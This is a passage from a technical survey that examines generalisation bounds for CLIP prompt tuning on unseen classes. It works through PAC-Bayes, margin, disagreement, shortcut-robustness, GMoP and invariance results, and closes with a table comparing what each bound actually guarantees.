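Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied this theorem to CLIP. Its text encoder reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 49,408. If all classes share a context of four tokens, there are $49{,}408^4$ possible contexts, and $\ln|\Theta|$ is 43.2. With 800 images, which is 16 for each of 50 base classes, and 95% confidence, the allowance is

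$$\sqrt{\frac{43.2 + 3.0}{1600}} \approx 0.17$$

A prompt with 10% error on its training images therefore has at most about 27% error on other images of the same classes. A separate context for each of the 50 classes would multiply $\ln|\Theta|$ by 50 and raise the allowance to 116 points, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

Counting treats "a photo of a" and four random tokens as equally plausible. Akinwande and colleagues get a tighter limit from a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives each prompt a prior probability before training and makes a smaller allowance for likelier prompts. Their prior is the probability $P(\theta)$ that the language model LLaMA-7B assigns to the text:

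$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(\theta)} + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 2}{2n-1}}$$

If the language model assigns a shared prompt a probability of one in a million, the allowance for 800 images falls from 17 to 12.6 points.

They tested both bounds on hand-written prompts and on prompts from a greedy search, which adds one token at a time, choosing whichever gives the highest training accuracy. The table shows results for CLIP's ViT-L/14 version, with a separate prompt for each class.

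| Dataset and prompts | Training error | Test error | Counting bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hand-written | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, greedy search | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100, greedy search, 20 images per class | 15.6% | 36.7% | 180.1% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, greedy search, 20 images per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 167.5% | 63.4% |

The ImageNet bound is about six points above the test error, which is very close for a large neural network. With 20 CIFAR-10 images per class, nearer to the benchmark's 16, the PAC-Bayes bound is loose but still below 100%. A smaller bound does not always mean a better classifier. On the same data, a linear probe had a test error of only 3.8% but a bound of 259%.

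The guarantee also requires that the image encoder was trained without the images used to choose the prompt. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify for CLIP.

CoOp learns 2,048 numbers instead of choosing tokens from a list. If each number takes 16 bits, $\ln|\Theta|$ is about 22,700 and the allowance for 800 images is 377 points. The allowance would fall below 100 points only if the developer stored each number in roughly one bit. Marouf and colleagues cite a different kind of bound, which limits the average difference between training and test accuracy to $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ is the information that the tuned prompt carries about its training data, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 800 images, 4 nats would limit the difference to 10 points, but $I$ is hard to measure for a real prompt.

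### Why the bound stops at the base classes

All these results limit the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error on the same classes. The training images come from 50 base classes, so $R$ is an average over further images of those 50. The label-swap argument rules out drawing any conclusion about new classes from these bounds, because the bound is the same in both worlds of the ladora and mirell example.

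The counting theorem can cover new classes if one adds the assumption that classes are independent random draws. The developer pairs off the 50 base classes at random and treats each pair as one example, whose score is the error in telling the two classes apart. There are then 25 examples instead of 800, and the allowance for a four-token context becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{46.2}{50}} \approx 0.96$$

This is a valid limit on the average error for a new random pair, and the developer can calculate it in advance. But it is useless here, since guessing between two names gives an error of 50%. With ImageNet's 500 base classes, the allowance would fall to 30 points, and getting it back to 17 points would take 1,600 base classes.

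### Which new images can tuning harm?

A more direct approach is to compare the tuned classifier with untuned CLIP. Let $v$ be the vector of a new-class image, $w_k$ the untuned vector of class $k$ and $f_k$ the tuned one, all of length 1. Suppose tuning moves no class vector by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\|f_k - w_k\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every new class } k$$

The image's untuned margin $m$ is the score of its correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when CLIP is right. After tuning, the lead of $y$ over any rival $c$ is

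$$v\cdot(f_y - f_c) = v\cdot(w_y - w_c) + v\cdot(f_y - w_y) - v\cdot(f_c - w_c) \ge m - 2\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because the inner product of a vector of length 1 with a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Tuning can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one only if the image's margin was at most $2\varepsilon$. It follows that

$$\text{tuned error} \le \text{untuned error} + \Pr[0 < m \le 2\varepsilon]$$

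and the last term limits the tuning loss on new classes. For example, if tuning moves every class vector by at most 0.01 and 6% of new images have a margin between 0 and 0.02, tuning can cost at most 6 points.

The argument applies to CoOp and KgCoOp, which leave the image vectors unchanged. If a method such as MaPLe also moves each image vector by at most $\eta$, the threshold becomes $2\varepsilon + 2\eta$.

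If the correct name has a similarity of 0.30 and its closest rival 0.25, tuning cannot change the answer when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.025. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1-\cos)$, so staying below this limit requires each tuned vector to have a cosine similarity of more than 0.9997 with its untuned counterpart.

Actual prompts move the class vectors much further. Even the generalisation prompt of Marouf and colleagues, which stays close to CLIP, has an average cosine similarity to it of only about 0.98. This means at least one class vector has moved by 0.2 or more, so $2\varepsilon$ is at least 0.4. CLIP's similarity between an image and a matching text is typically around 0.3, so hardly any image has a margin that large, and the bound has no practical use.

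Staying close to CLIP still improves accuracy on new classes. In single runs on Flowers102, using the best mixing proportion for each run, accuracy on the new species rose from 65.32% without a penalty for moving away from CLIP to 70.99% with a penalty weight of 1 and 75.89% with a weight of 8. On Caltech101, a weight of 8 raised accuracy on new classes from 92.90% to 94.43%.

The bound is loose partly because it counts movements that cancel out. If two class vectors both move by 0.2 in nearly the same direction, their movements might differ by only 0.02. The difference between their scores then changes by at most 0.02, while the bound allows 0.4. We can therefore replace $2\varepsilon$ with the largest difference between the movements of any two new classes. This may tighten the bound a lot for prompt tuning, because all classes share the same context.

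### Names are enough to measure the movement

A developer who knows the names of the new classes can measure $\varepsilon$ for them without any images. The text encoder processes each name with the original prompt and with the tuned one, and the distance between the two outputs is how far the class vector has moved.

Controlling $\varepsilon$ is harder before the new names are known. KgCoOp's penalty averages over the base names, and a context that hardly moves their vectors could still move another name's vector far. The developer could add the new names to the penalty or, if they are still unknown, a large general vocabulary. Adding the new names would use information that CoOp does not use in training, so the developer would need to disclose this in a comparison.

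The margins are the real obstacle, because calculating them requires knowing which name is correct. A developer with unlabelled images of the new classes can avoid this by comparing the two models' predictions. Tuning can make a correct answer wrong only by changing it, so

$$\text{tuning loss on new classes} \le \Pr[\text{tuned and untuned predictions differ}]$$

Suppose the predictions before and after tuning differ on 5% of 1,000 unlabelled images. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can say with 95% confidence that the expected disagreement rate is at most about 8.9%, so tuning has lowered accuracy by at most about 8.9 points. CoOp's accuracy on the new flower classes fell by 18.13 points, so the models before and after tuning must have disagreed on at least 18.13% of the test images.

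This guarantee needs no labels and no assumption about how base and new classes are related, provided the unlabelled images are a random sample of those the model will receive. The label-swap argument does not contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee only limits the change in error from untuned CLIP. If CLIP is wrong on 10% of the new images in one world and 90% in the other, a 5% disagreement rate between the tuned and untuned models limits the tuned error to 15% and 95% respectively. A developer would still need to know CLIP's own error on the new classes to limit the tuned model's error.

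### A margin theorem for attacked images

In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use a margin argument to analyse adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. Training a prompt on such images can make it more robust, but the researchers found that this robustness did not transfer well. As training continued, the loss on attacked images stayed stable for base classes but rose for new ones.

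Their explanation is that the prompt learns shortcuts, features that help to separate the base classes but not the new ones. In a toy example, each point has two coordinates. The base classes "bird" and "non-bird" are centred at (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3). In the new data the vertical coordinate is reversed, so the centres are (1.5, −3) and (−1.5, 3). The vertical coordinate separates the base classes more widely, so ordinary training relies mainly on it and scores 0% on attacked new data. The base data alone do not show which coordinate is reliable. If the horizontal coordinate had been reversed instead, training on the vertical one would have worked.

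To get a guarantee, they assume that every image vector $z$ is the sum of a semantic part $s$ and a shortcut part $u$, which lie in perpendicular subspaces $S$ and $U$. They make three further assumptions:

- The shortcut part has length at most $B$.
- The class vectors from hand-written prompts lie entirely in $S$.
- For a share of at least $1-\zeta$ of new-class images, the semantic part gives the correct class a lead of at least $\gamma$ under the hand-written prompts.

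Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ be the largest distance between a tuned class vector and its hand-written counterpart, and $\varepsilon_U$ the length of the largest component of a tuned vector in $U$. The theorem is that if

$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\,\varepsilon_U$$

then the error on new classes is at most $\zeta$, however the shortcut parts change. For example, $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} = 0.03$, $B = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_U = 0.02$ add up to 0.08, so a lead of 0.10 would be enough.

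The last term is unnecessary. The hand-written class vectors have no component in $U$, so the shortcut part of an image has no effect on its untuned scores, and $\gamma$ is a margin for the whole image vector. The simple margin argument then gives the same conclusion under the weaker condition $\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$. In the example, a lead of 0.07 would be enough. The theorem might make better use of the distinction between $S$ and $U$ if it measured movement within each separately.

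The guaranteed accuracy is never higher than the untuned classifier's, since that classifier is right whenever the margin is at least $\gamma$. The next table gives accuracy on new classes, averaged over the 11 datasets. The untuned model is TeCoA, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. APT is ordinary prompt tuning on attacked images. ADAPT, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps the tuned vectors near the hand-written ones and perpendicular to "decoy" prompts that learn the shortcuts.

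| Model | New classes, unaltered images | New classes, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, untuned | 42.16% | 16.14% |
| APT | 30.13% | 10.96% |
| ADAPT | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| ADAPT without the penalty for leaving hand-written prompts | 34.14% | 12.54% |
| ADAPT without the perpendicularity penalty | 37.52% | 13.16% |

On unaltered images, $\zeta$ is at least 57.84%, so the theorem could not guarantee an accuracy above 42.16%. On attacks aimed at the untuned classifier, it could not guarantee an accuracy above 16.14%. Both penalties help in practice, though the guarantee requires only one of them.

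A developer can calculate $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ from the names of the new classes, but has to assume $\gamma$ and $\zeta$, which depend on new images and their labels. The division into $S$ and $U$ is also an idealisation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They found some support for it on the texture dataset DTD, where they used the base classes to learn how to split image vectors into two parts. One part worked better for recognising base classes and the other for recognising new ones.

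### New-class error on the right-hand side

Hua and colleagues prove a bound for GMoP, their method for mixed base and new images. It covers the sum $\mathcal R$ of three expected losses: the loss for naming base classes, the loss for naming new classes, and the loss for ranking base images above new ones. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the theorem is

$$\mathcal R \;\lesssim\; \hat{\mathcal R}' + L_{\text{new}} + \mathcal C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_b}}\right) + \frac{\|\mathcal E - \mathcal E'\|_\infty}{(C_b + C_n)!}$$

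| Term | Meaning | Available before new-class labels? |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat{\mathcal R}'$ | Loss on base images, including the pretend-new classes used to train the detector | Yes |
| $L_{\text{new}}$ | Expected cross-entropy loss of untuned CLIP on new classes | No |
| $\mathcal C/\sqrt K$ | Error from using only $K$ splits into pretend-base and pretend-new classes | Yes, given the complexity $\mathcal C$ of the model family |
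| $\mathcal C/\sqrt{N_b}$ | Error from having only $N_b$ base images | Yes, given $\mathcal C$ |
| $\|\mathcal E - \mathcal E'\|_\infty/(C_b+C_n)!$ | Difference between real and pretend splits, for $C_b$ base and $C_n$ new classes | No |

The new-class loss $L_{\text{new}}$ is also one of the three parts of $\mathcal R$. Subtracting it from both sides leaves a bound on the other two parts, which gives no information about how well the system names new classes. Hua and colleagues state in their appendix that without prior knowledge of the new classes, "we cannot bound the expected error", and they suggest better prompts or stronger pretrained models to reduce it. DeCoOp's theorem has the same limitation because it assumes a bound on CLIP's naming loss for new images.

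The remaining bound is also very loose. With GMoP's three splits, 512-dimensional vectors and a radius of 1 for the family of detectors, the formula in the appendix gives an allowance of 27 times the largest possible detection loss. Reducing the allowance to that maximum would take more than 10,000 splits. In the experiments, the score rose with the number of splits on Flowers102 and SUN397, but GMoP uses three to save computation.

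### From pretend-new to real new classes

The last term of the bound can be too large to ignore, even though its denominator for 102 flower species is 102!, a number with 162 digits. The numerator is a difference between probability densities, which can be just as large. The factorial appears to come from the volume of the space of possible splits, which shrinks as the number of classes grows, and a density over a small space has to be high for the total probability to be one.

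For example, suppose all possible splits lie on an interval of length 1/100, with the real ones spread evenly over the left half and the pretend ones over the right half. Each density is 200 on its own half and 0 on the other, so the largest difference is 200, and multiplying by the length of the interval gives 2. An interval of length 1/1,000,000 would give the same result, because the densities would be 10,000 times as high. Two distributions that don't overlap always give at least 2, however many classes there are.

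Real and pretend splits may well not overlap, because the pretend-new classes are drawn from the base classes, which include no real new classes. The bound would then be uninformative about detection unless we assume that the detector behaves similarly on both kinds of split, which a developer can't verify from base images.

Results on pretend-new classes can also be a poor guide in practice. Marouf and colleagues tried to choose DMC's mixing proportion by dividing the base classes into two random halves and treating one as new. In every case, this gave the same proportion as maximising accuracy on base images. This choice lowered the harmonic mean by an average of 7.19 points on Flowers102 and 0.29 points on Caltech101, compared with the best proportion for each run. Both halves had been used to train the prompts, so neither was really new. Holding classes out before training, as Le Cacheux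 and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

Choosing the proportion from new-class results on other datasets worked much better. They tried all 55 pairs of benchmark datasets, chose the best proportion on each pair and applied it to the other nine. The median loss was 0.15 points in harmonic mean, and the worst was 1.19. This approach assumes that datasets resemble one another, but this is easy to test when labelled new classes from several datasets are available.

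### A penalty that treats all classes alike

Marouf and colleagues also prove a theoretical result about penalties such as KgCoOp's. They call a penalty class-permutation invariant if renumbering the classes leaves it unchanged. With the tuned class vectors as the rows of a matrix $f$, the untuned ones as the rows of $w$, and any reordering $\Pi$ of the rows, the condition is

$$R(\Pi f, \Pi w) = R(f, w)$$

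KgCoOp's penalty is invariant because it gives every class the same weight. A penalty that weights dogs twice as much as cats is not invariant, because swapping the two classes changes the result. The definition is motivated by the idea that a penalty should not depend on which classes are in the base set, but it only covers reordering the classes within a given set. KgCoOp's penalty satisfies the definition but can still change when a different class replaces one in the base set.

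Their Proposition 1 compares two prompts from otherwise identical training procedures. One has a penalty that violates invariance and the other has an invariant penalty. If $\theta$ is the prompt with the violation, $Y_b$ a base label drawn at random, and $M$ the number of new classes, then under idealised assumptions

$$\text{loss of new accuracy from the violation} \ge \frac{I(\theta; Y_b)}{\log M}$$

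The mutual information $I(\theta; Y_b)$ measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the label. If it is 0.1 nats and there are 50 new classes, the violation makes the result worse by at least $0.1/\ln 50 = 0.026$, or 2.6 percentage points.

There are four listed assumptions:

1. Whenever renumbering the classes changes the penalty, it also changes the distribution of the prompts that training produces.
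2. Both prompts have the same entropy $\kappa$, which measures how much information a prompt can carry.
3. Once the prompt is known, a random base label and a random new label are independent.
4. The prompt with the invariant penalty uses all its capacity for information about new labels, and its accuracy reaches the highest value that the proof allows.

The proof treats information as a fixed budget. By the second and third assumptions, information about base labels leaves less room for information about the new label $Y_n$:

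$$I(\theta; Y_b) + I(\theta; Y_n) \le \kappa$$

Fano's inequality then limits accuracy by the available information. If $I_X$ is the information that an image carries about its own label, and all quantities are in bits,

$$\text{new accuracy} \le \frac{I(\theta; Y_n) + I_X + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

This step also assumes that the prompt does not change how much information an image contains about its label. The prompt with the invariant penalty has an accuracy of exactly $(\kappa + I_X + 1)/\log_2 M$ by the fourth assumption. Subtracting the limit for the other prompt gives the result.

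The fourth assumption cannot hold if photographs identify their classes. With 50 new classes, $\log_2 M$ is 5.64 bits. If an expert can always name the class from the photograph, $I_X$ is also 5.64 bits, and the formula gives an accuracy of at least $6.64/5.64$, or 118%. Accuracy stays at or below 100% only if $\kappa + I_X$ is at most 4.64 bits, which requires quite ambiguous images. Marouf and colleagues call the fourth assumption a best case and acknowledge that, where it fails, the bound can overstate the loss.

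### What can a prompt reveal about a fixed base set?

Another problem is that the mutual information $I(\theta; Y_b)$ is zero when the base set is fixed, so the guaranteed loss is zero too, whatever penalty the developer used. Suppose the base set always consists of the same 51 species, and a developer tunes a prompt and then draws one of the 51 names at random. Knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the name, since each still has a probability of 1/51.

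To avoid this, the proof also treats the choice of base classes as random. If a random half of the 102 species becomes the base set and the prompt reveals which half, it narrows a random base label from 102 possibilities to 51. This provides $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information about the label, the most possible with a random half. The formula would then give a loss of $0.69/\ln 51$, or 17.6 points.

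But any prompt trained on the base classes may contain information about which classes they were, even if the penalty is perfectly invariant, because the cross-entropy loss depends on those classes. The fourth assumption rules this out by setting the invariant prompt's information about the base labels to zero. Marouf and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the information that cross-entropy adds to both prompts.

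CoOp shows that invariance guarantees little by itself. It has no penalty, which amounts to a penalty of zero however the classes are numbered, so it satisfies the condition but still loses 11 points on new classes. Marouf and colleagues' experiments do not measure the predicted harm from violating invariance. They trained one penalty that violates it, a version of KgCoOp's with unequal weights, and it gave no gain beyond what they got by adjusting the strength of the ordinary penalty.

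Even if all the assumptions held, Proposition 1 would give a lower bound on how much worse one kind of penalty does than an ideal alternative, not an upper bound on the new-class error.

### How the results compare

The following table applies the same test to these results and to those for attributes, random classes and pretraining.

| Result | What it limits | What it assumes or needs to know about new classes | Does it limit new-class error in advance? |
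|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute codes, Palatucci and colleagues | New-class error | Classes are random draws and attribute mistakes are independent | Yes, under these assumptions, but the limit is weak |
| Attribute distances, Xu and colleagues | New-class error | The attribute detectors' error rate on new images | No |
| Attribute tables, Mazzetto and colleagues | The lowest error that any method can guarantee | An accurate table and perfect detectors | Yes, under these assumptions |
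| Distance between domains, Ben-David and colleagues | Error on new data | Unlabelled new data and the best joint error | No |
| Few-shot transfer, Galanti and colleagues | Average error over random new classes | Classes are random draws, with a few labelled images of each new class | Yes, but the limit is above 100% for existing datasets |
| Held-out classes with Hoeffding's inequality | Average error over random new tasks | Classes are random draws | Yes, with enough held-out tasks |
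| Pretraining loss, Oko and colleagues | Average divergence from the true class probabilities | Captions contain all the information about the class, and the text distribution of each class is known | No useful limit for rare classes |
| Counting and PAC-Bayes bounds, Akinwande and colleagues | Base-class error | Nothing | No |
| Margin argument | Tuning loss on new classes | The margins of new images | No |
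| Disagreement with untuned CLIP | Tuning loss on new classes | Unlabelled new images | No, but it limits the tuning loss without labels |
| Semantic and shortcut parts, Chen and colleagues | New-class error | The margin $\gamma$ and failure rate $\zeta$ on new images | No |
| GMoP bound, Hua and colleagues | Combined loss for naming and detection | The new-class loss itself, and the shift from pretend to real splits | No |
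| Invariant penalties, Marouf and colleagues | The minimum cost of a non-invariant penalty | Four idealised assumptions | No |
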